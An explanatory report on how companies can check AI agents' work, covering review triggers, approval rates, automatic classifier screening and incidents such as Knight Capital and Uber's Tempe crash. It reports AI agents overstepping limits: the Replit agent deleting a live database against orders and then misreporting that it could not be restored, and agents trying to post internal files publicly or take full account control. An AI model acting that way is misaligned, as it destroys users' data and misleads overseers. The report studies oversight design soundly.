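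BIRD's developers used two independent rounds of answer-writing followed by an expert review, and still missed these errors. Specialists overlooked a kindergarten column, so a finance manager can't be expected to find a faulty join by reading the query.

Ma and colleagues' scoring programs accept any response that contains the right answer, even if it also contains wrong statements, so 57% may be too high. The researchers also left out open questions, such as why sales are falling, because these have no single right answer, though managers often ask them.

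*Argo-Bench* argues that a test on real company data can measure only whether the agent agrees with the people who wrote the answers. Invented companies avoid this problem. *FinBalance* (2026), for example, generates business documents from human-written rules and calculates the correct accounts from a ledger. It can therefore plant 23 kinds of inconsistency at known locations. But the invented records contain only the kinds of disorder that somebody thought to include, and may leave out real ones, such as a storekeeper entering deliveries a day late.

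An AI model graded the answers in *APEX-Accounting* and agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of the criteria they checked, so grading errors can't explain the low scores. All criteria count equally, though, so a wrong total lowers the score no more than a missing remark. Mercor and Ramp, which has its own accounting agent, made the test. They keep the 160 tasks secret, which stops models from learning the answers but also stops outsiders from checking the tasks.

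*Messier* (2026) compares results across many tests. Business workflows score lowest of its five groups, at 0.57, even though the score uses the best result from any available model on each task. The paper also finds that the scoring rule can change the result. In the accounting test, the top figure is 56%, 21.5% or 2.6%, depending on whether the score counts criteria met, tasks solved at least once or tasks solved every time. None of these figures can serve as the error rate of the manufacturer's own agent. The company has to estimate that rate by checking a sample of the agent's reports.

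### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

The 237-page report cited books and articles that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court case, attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem and alerted the press. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, writes that Rudge came across a book by a law professor that he had never heard of and that was outside her field.

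Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance (2025) released. Its staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte described both jobs as "publishing related tasks". The staff had been trained to compare AI output with its sources, and their review corrected some errors but missed others. Few companies would set up a checkpoint for formatting footnotes, but a tool that completes a citation has to supply the missing details and can invent them.

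The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also missed the errors. On 1 July, it sent Deloitte 12 corrections to the draft, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Somebody had evidently tested the links but not looked for the cited books. A later check of each reference against its source marked many as "unable to find" and also found smaller mistakes, such as a Senate report credited to the wrong committee. Most of this checking involved searching for each title and required no knowledge of welfare law.

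In September, the department asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11 and complained that Deloitte had never told it AI had caused the errors. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value.

Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but its earlier letter had described a review that took place and didn't find everything. If the staff skipped the review procedure, Deloitte has to enforce it, but if they followed it and still missed invented books, the procedure has to change.

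Deloitte issued the corrected version in late September, after a review under its chief risk officer, and insisted that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, lists further corrections in February 2026, which suggests that the review missed some errors. The case shows that a report can pass through two organisations without anyone comparing it with its sources, but it isn't evidence of how often AI miscalculates, because it involved citations and a legal summary.

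### What accounting rules already require

Accountants have long had to decide whether an error is material, meaning that its size or nature would change a reasonable reader's decision. A common rule of thumb treated errors below 5% as immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, rejected relying on such thresholds alone. Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* explains that a company may start from 5% but then has to consider all the relevant circumstances.

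The double count shows why a single percentage is unreliable. An extra $0.5 million is 5% of the subsidiary's revenue but about 17% of its gross profit, which rises from $3.0 million to $3.5 million. If overheads are $2.8 million, the same $0.5 million more than triples operating profit, from $0.2 million to $0.7 million.

The bulletin applies to financial statements and doesn't define materiality for other purposes (Federal Register, 1999). But a company can borrow the idea for internal reports by working out how large an error would have to be to change a decision. The subsidiary hires operators if its margin passes 32%. If the true margin is 30%, double-counting about $294,000 of revenue is enough to push the reported margin past that threshold, so a useful check has to detect errors of that size.

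The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets American standards for auditors of listed companies, applies the same reasoning to managers' own reviews. It expects auditors to consider whether such a review is precise enough to catch a material error. A manager who investigates only when revenue differs from the budget by more than 10% will miss the 5% double count. When auditors rely on information the company produced, they must also test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over it, because even a correct calculation gives the wrong margin if the table omits a warehouse.

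In February 2026, COSO, a committee supported by five accounting and finance organisations, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). According to the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*, it applies the five components of COSO's existing general framework for internal control, such as risk assessment. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) says the guidance focuses on what the AI does, including generating insights and processing transactions. AI analysis therefore needs controls even when the AI doesn't act on it.

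The accounting firm EisnerAmper (2026) concludes from the guidance that companies should treat AI output as assertions that need validation. For the subsidiary, the 33.3% figure would be a claim until somebody found evidence for it. The advice is sensible, but adopting a framework doesn't prove that anybody follows it. According to Paoli, the UK's accounting regulator warned in June 2025 that the four largest accounting firms, including Deloitte, weren't monitoring how AI affected the quality of their audits.

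### Triggers for figures

Triggers for analysis have to depend on where a figure comes from and what people do with it.

A company should check a figure before it shares it with outsiders, for example in a loan application or a report to shareholders, because it can't correct every copy afterwards and the recipients have no ledger to compare the figure with.

Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a product line, also justify a check. The company could require every such proposal to list the figures it is based on, so the reviewer knows which ones to trace.

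A person should also check the agent's work closely when it uses a new definition or data source. The first time the agent calculates margin by delivery date, for example, somebody should compare the result with the ledger. Later runs of the same query need less attention, but they can still go wrong. If the subsidiary used to send every order in a single delivery, the faulty join would have given the right revenue for years and failed only when a second warehouse opened and orders were split.

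Comparing the agent's revenue with the ledger would have exposed that failure at once. An ordinary program can do this after every run and alert a person if the two differ by more than a set limit. The limit has to be larger than the usual timing differences, such as those caused by a delivery on the last day of the quarter, and smaller than the $294,000 that would change the decision. If timing differences rarely exceed $100,000, a limit of $150,000 would work. If they often reached $400,000, no limit would separate them from real errors, and the company would first have to align the dates used in the two records.

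| Trigger | A figure it would hold | A figure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the company | the margin in a loan application | the same margin in an internal report |
| Supports a decision that is hard to reverse | the margin behind a closure | a figure that slowly changes managers' opinions |
| New definition or source | the first margin by delivery date | an old query after the company starts splitting shipments |
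| Contradicts another record | revenue of $10.5 million when the ledger has $10.0 million | a forecast, for which no second record exists |

These triggers are based on the kinds of error described above, not on a trial, so the company should also review a sample of the reports they don't flag.

### Reading, recalculating and reconciling

How someone checks a figure also matters. Deloitte's client checked the report before publication but sent corrections only for broken links and page numbers.

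Reading is the quickest method, and how well it works depends on what the reader knows. Rudge spotted the false book because he knew the professor's field. A reader without such knowledge can notice that the text gives 35% where the table gives 33.3%, but has no reason to doubt a total of $10.5 million.

To recalculate a figure, the reviewer has to start from the order records and write a new query, preferably without having seen the agent's. Rerunning the agent's query returns the same wrong revenue, and dividing $3.5 million by $10.5 million again gives the same wrong margin.

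Jin and Zhu built an agent that ran its own queries to test each official answer step by step. In BIRD Mini-Dev, people confirmed 83% of the errors it reported. The agent found about 86% of the 161 faulty questions that an earlier team of experts had identified, and 42% more faulty questions in total than that team. People made the final judgement, so the result supports giving reviewers such a tool more than replacing them with it.

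Reconciliation compares the figure with a separate record and explains any difference. The ledger shows that the revenue figure is $0.5 million too high, and a list of orders that appear more than once shows why. Software can compare the totals, but the company shouldn't leave the explanation to an agent alone, because the best model met only 59.4% of the criteria on reconciliation tasks.

| Error | Reading | Recalculation from the order records | Reconciliation with the ledger |
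|---|---|---|---|
| The join counts split shipments twice | unlikely to find it | finds it with a new query | finds it |
| The agent assigns sales to the wrong product line | unlikely to find it | finds it | finds it only if the ledger separates the lines |
| Somebody entered a January sale in December | unlikely to find it | misses it | misses it if the ledger has the same date |
| The agent gives a false reason for a real change | finds it if the reader knows the business | misses it | finds it if the reason involves an amount |

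Totals can match even when their parts are wrong. If the agent assigns $1 million of sales to the wrong product line, company revenue is still $10.0 million. A manager deciding whether to close one line therefore needs a reconciliation for that line. The error in the January sale is harder to find because it appears in both the order records and the ledger. Only outside evidence, such as a signed delivery note, can reveal it.

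A reviewer can also check an agent's explanation against the accounts. Suppose the margin really does rise from 30% to 33% on revenue of $10.0 million, and the agent attributes the rise to cheaper freight. Direct costs must then have fallen by $300,000. If the freight account shows a saving of only $40,000, something else caused most of the rise, and the manager should find out what it was before basing next year's budget on the higher margin.

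## Approval records and incidents from systems in use

In an experiment, the researchers know where the errors are, so they can count how many a reviewer misses. A company that uses an agent every day rarely knows where the errors are, but it can record how often people approve, reject or interrupt the agent's work. After a serious loss, it may also find out what went wrong.

Most published records of this kind come from programming, where people adopted agents early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code originally asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic has published figures on how people answered these requests.

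### What programmers approve

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. When Claude Code instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of plans.

A permission request shows one technical command, and a user may see dozens in an afternoon. A plan comes up less often and describes the work in ordinary language, so people probably read it more carefully. But a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch.

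Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. In June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that people still saw. Those who approve most readily have probably turned them off, so the rate may understate how freely users let commands run.

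In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching the work and intervening when necessary (on the loop).

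The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and many interruptions were unrelated to errors. Users supplied missing information or a correction in 32% of them, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The figures also don't show whether the people who skip approvals are the same people who interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent from the start, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

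Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as sending an e-mail). People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A company that assigned reviewers by difficulty would involve people more often in the complex tasks. An AI model classified the calls and tended to label them as involving people when they did not, so both figures are probably too high.

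Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If the same were true of the manufacturer's 1,000 proposals an hour, a checkpoint for irreversible actions would stop eight an hour, and three reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each. But nearly half of the calls came from software work, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Purchasing agents may take irreversible actions much more often.

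### Two explanations for a high approval rate

A 97% approval rate, like the buyer's run of 50 approved orders, could come from a careful reviewer or from one who isn't reading the requests. The table shows two invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous.

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Dangerous requests rejected | 18 | 1 |
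| Harmless requests rejected | 12 | 29 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 2 | 19 |

Someone who thoroughly checked 300 of the approved requests would find, on average, about six dangerous ones for the inattentive reviewer and fewer than one for the attentive reviewer. Checking the 30 rejections takes less work. The attentive reviewer was right to reject 60% of them and the inattentive reviewer 3%. But this second check can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejects only one obviously disastrous command and approves the other 19 dangerous ones has made no incorrect rejections.

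The company can also compare approval rates for different actions. If a user approves 97% of commands that read files and 97% of commands that delete them, they probably aren't considering what each command does. Response times offer some evidence too, because nobody can read a long command in half a second. A ten-minute response is harder to interpret, since the user may have been away from the computer.

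Planting errors tests reviewers more directly. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, paid testers stopped 13.6% of them, while its automatic screening stopped 89%. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the 97% approval rate entirely to a good agent.

### Replacing the requests with automatic screening

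In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The screening replaces the user's decision about each command, but users still approve plans, answer the agent's questions and review the finished work.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, as do edits to files within the project, because the user can review and undo them. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks the remaining actions. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then looks more carefully at anything it flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for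 another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 20 times as many as the full process. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

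In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed change didn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. A classifier could make the same mistake with a purchasing agent, by wrongly treating a manager's message to "make sure we never run out of bearings" as authorisation for a five-year contract.

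Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also depends on what share of each group's sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones, automatic screening would have more sessions with such harm (72 versus 63) despite its lower percentage.

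Customers' accounts are favourable, but Anthropic, the supplier, selected them and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, a manager at the health technology company Garner Health describes the earlier system as a tedious cycle of maintaining lists of approved commands.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that screening is better than constant requests, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in live use, and in its earlier post it called the screening "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks each action. The choice between screening and human review therefore depends on how many dangerous actions a company's own reviewers stop. A classifier that misses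 one dangerous action in six is a great improvement on reviewers who stop one in seven, but a poor substitute for an engineer who examines the press.

### What review costs

A widely repeated figure is that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the cost of running an AI agent at a bank. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB presents it as a finding by the consultancy McKinsey in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times.

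McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for an agent doing a customer service task in banking, oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of variable costs, meaning those that rise with each use. Fees for the AI model "frequently" make up another 20% to 25%. These shares are a consultant's estimates, and other companies can't check them because McKinsey doesn't name a bank or explain how it calculated them.

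In one example from the article, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000 to run, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 per additional customer. If oversight makes up 70% to 75% of that $2, people's time costs about $1.45 per customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of customer sign-ups at banks, so one review would cost roughly $7 to $15. The figures may describe different agents, so this estimate indicates only the order of magnitude.

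Oversight takes a large share of the cost partly because the AI is cheap. If model fees halved and nothing else changed, oversight's share would rise from about 73% to 82%. The proportions can also be very different for other work. McKinsey notes that writing software uses a lot of computing, and at one software company, spending on a single AI tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026.

A high share therefore isn't a reason to remove reviewers. Under the review formula, a $15 review with a 1% chance of preventing a $10,000 fraud prevents $100 in losses on average, whatever its share of the total. Wei You Pan asks banks for the missing evidence on where people catch important problems or change the agent's actions and where they only add delay. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. This saves money safely if the agent has fewer difficult cases, but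 not if the company only changes which cases it labels difficult.

### Reviewing three times as much work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of review as output grows. It followed 802 developers at the software company just mentioned from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before they take effect.

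By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. An AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The table multiplies these shares by the number of pull requests to show how the work changed. It starts from 100 pull requests, and the later figures are approximate.

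| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |

Together, the reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but approvals without comment almost tripled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on around three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had time for only a fixed amount of detailed review, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

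The quality of the software didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The company may have been reviewing many changes unnecessarily, or the unreviewed changes may contain defects that haven't been found. The researchers warn that their measures miss faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. A person could settle the question by thoroughly checking a random sample of the unreviewed changes.

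The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so its output probably grew faster than most companies' would. Late in the study, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of which code people no longer read. Otherwise, which changes get human review will depend on how busy the reviewers are, and a risky one may go through unread.

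Other, less clear evidence suggests that the problem is wider. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Their answers are estimates, and people with too much to review may have been more willing to take part.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compared review rates in public AI projects on GitHub. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Among the heavy users that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A company that reports only its average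 review rate could miss that its busiest agents get the least scrutiny.

### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

Incidents can show more exactly where a safeguard failed. One of the best documented happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm. According to an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its software turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The trades covered more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. The software was an ordinary trading program, not an AI agent, but it also acted without waiting for anyone's approval.

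Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated e-mails that named the faulty part of the software and described an error. Nobody acted on them. According to the SEC, Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. The first arrived at about 8:00 and trading began at 9:30, so staff had roughly an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had no rule requiring anyone to read the messages, and no control that delayed trading until someone had.

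Knight had also set limits on how much capital it would put at risk. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary for law students, explains that the firm hadn't connected its risk-monitoring tool to the entry of orders, so orders continued after trading exceeded the limits.

After trading started, the firm lost an average of $10 million a minute, and its staff didn't know why. They removed the new software from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. A person who can intervene but doesn't understand the fault may therefore add to the damage. A simple rule to stop the software once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted would have worked better. The software traded an average of 1.9 million shares for each small order, so this rule would have ended the error almost immediately.

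### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told it to make no further changes without his permission. According to his public posts at the time, the agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had set a trigger for review by telling the agent that any change required his approval. But nothing in the software checked whether he had approved the agent's command, so the database accepted it. He had no chance to use his judgement because he learned of the deletion only afterwards.

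The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost recoverable data. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether an action is reversible. An agent that wrongly considers a deletion reversible is more dangerous, because it may delete the data without asking.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Once they are separate, a stray command during development can destroy only test data. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

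Software can also show a person what an action will do before it happens. In the business system that Pan and Hou describe, a tool that makes irreversible changes must first produce a preview that includes the number of records affected. It is harder to approve a request without thinking when it reads "delete all 2,400 records" than when it reads "run database update".

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A person sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

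The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. The alert to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres away.

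Nobody can react to an alert in 0.2 seconds, but the investigators concluded that an operator who had been watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator had been looking at a phone, which they identified as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against a predictable loss of attention. The company had removed a second employee from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings of its operators.

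The safeguard thus depended on a person paying attention for hours while almost nothing happened. The alert couldn't make up for a lapse because it came too late for anyone to act on it. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving. A company may see the human monitor as an extra layer of protection and then remove the others because the monitor is there.

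### Losses that didn't happen

Incidents like these become public because something went wrong. If a buyer rejects a disastrous order, no newspaper reports it, and the company may never find out how much the order would have cost. Accounts of incidents can therefore show how a safeguard failed but not how often it works.

Anthropic has published three cases in which its screening prevented harm within the company. In one, an agent couldn't upload an internal report to a company drive and tried to post it on a public website instead. In another, an agent was about to shut down processes on around 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for permission to read billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control over the account. The screening blocked the actions each time, and the agent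 then found a safer way or asked the user.

These cases are useful because they describe the action that the screening stopped, but Anthropic, which sells the product, selected them. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar actions got through. The records on Knight and Tempe come from public investigators, who had no product to sell. The study by He and colleagues relied on the software company for data, but the company took no part in the analysis.

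A company can partly fill this gap with its own log. Whenever a reviewer stops a recommendation, somebody records what was wrong and estimates the loss that would have followed. After a year, the manufacturer might find that its buyer prevented an estimated $40,000 of losses in 300 hours of checking, and that most of those losses came from a single supplier. Someone other than the reviewer needs to check the estimates, because reviewers whose jobs depend on the log have a reason to exaggerate.

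### When harm is faster than people

The incidents differ most in how long a person had to act.

| Incident | Trigger | What happened to it | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, before trading | none, only unread e-mails | nothing stopped the start of trading | about 90 minutes |
| Knight, during trading | capital limits | exceeding them didn't stop the orders | each minute cost about $10 million |
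| Replit | an instruction to ask first | the agent ignored it | none |
| Tempe | an alert to the operator | it sounded too late | 0.2 seconds after the alert, longer for someone watching the road |

More time doesn't guarantee a better result. Months passed before anyone outside found the invented references in Deloitte's report, and years before the Dutch benefits agency corrected its risk model. But with too little time, even a skilled and attentive reviewer can't help. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the loss before a person stops it is:

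loss = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to understand + minutes to act)

Suppose a supplier's website fails to confirm a $500 order for bearings, and the manufacturer's agent resends it every ten seconds. If the buyer doesn't notice for 45 minutes, the agent will have placed 270 orders worth $135,000. Requiring a person to approve orders above $10,000 wouldn't stop any of them, because each order is for only $500. A limit of 20 orders an hour to one supplier would stop the agent after about three minutes, at $10,000. The buyer could then find the cause and cancel the duplicates.

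Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend several such limits, one inside another. The limits might restrict which files an agent can reach, how often it can use an outside service and how much it can spend in total. If one limit fails to stop an error, the next still caps the damage. This is a design proposal rather than a tested result, and they acknowledge that tighter limits also prevent useful work.

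People may loosen or remove a limit that often stops the agent without good reason. Uber introduced its one-second delay to avoid unnecessary braking. Similarly, if the manufacturer's limit of 20 orders blocks normal restocking every Monday, somebody will probably raise it to 500. The company should base the limit on its records of ordinary days and test what happens when the agent reaches it.

To decide whether a person can prevent the harm, the company needs to measure how long reviewers take to respond to an unexpected alert, including at night and during holidays, and how long they have before the harm becomes irreversible. If the supplier ships after 30 minutes and one alert in ten waits for an hour, review will fail for at least a tenth of urgent orders, however good the buyer is. The average response time would not show this, because the late responses cause the failures.

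An engineer has days to examine the press before the postponed inspection is due, so a checkpoint can work. If the press overheats while running, the engineer may have only seconds, so the press should stop by itself at a temperature the company has set in advance. The engineer should then decide when it is safe to restart it.
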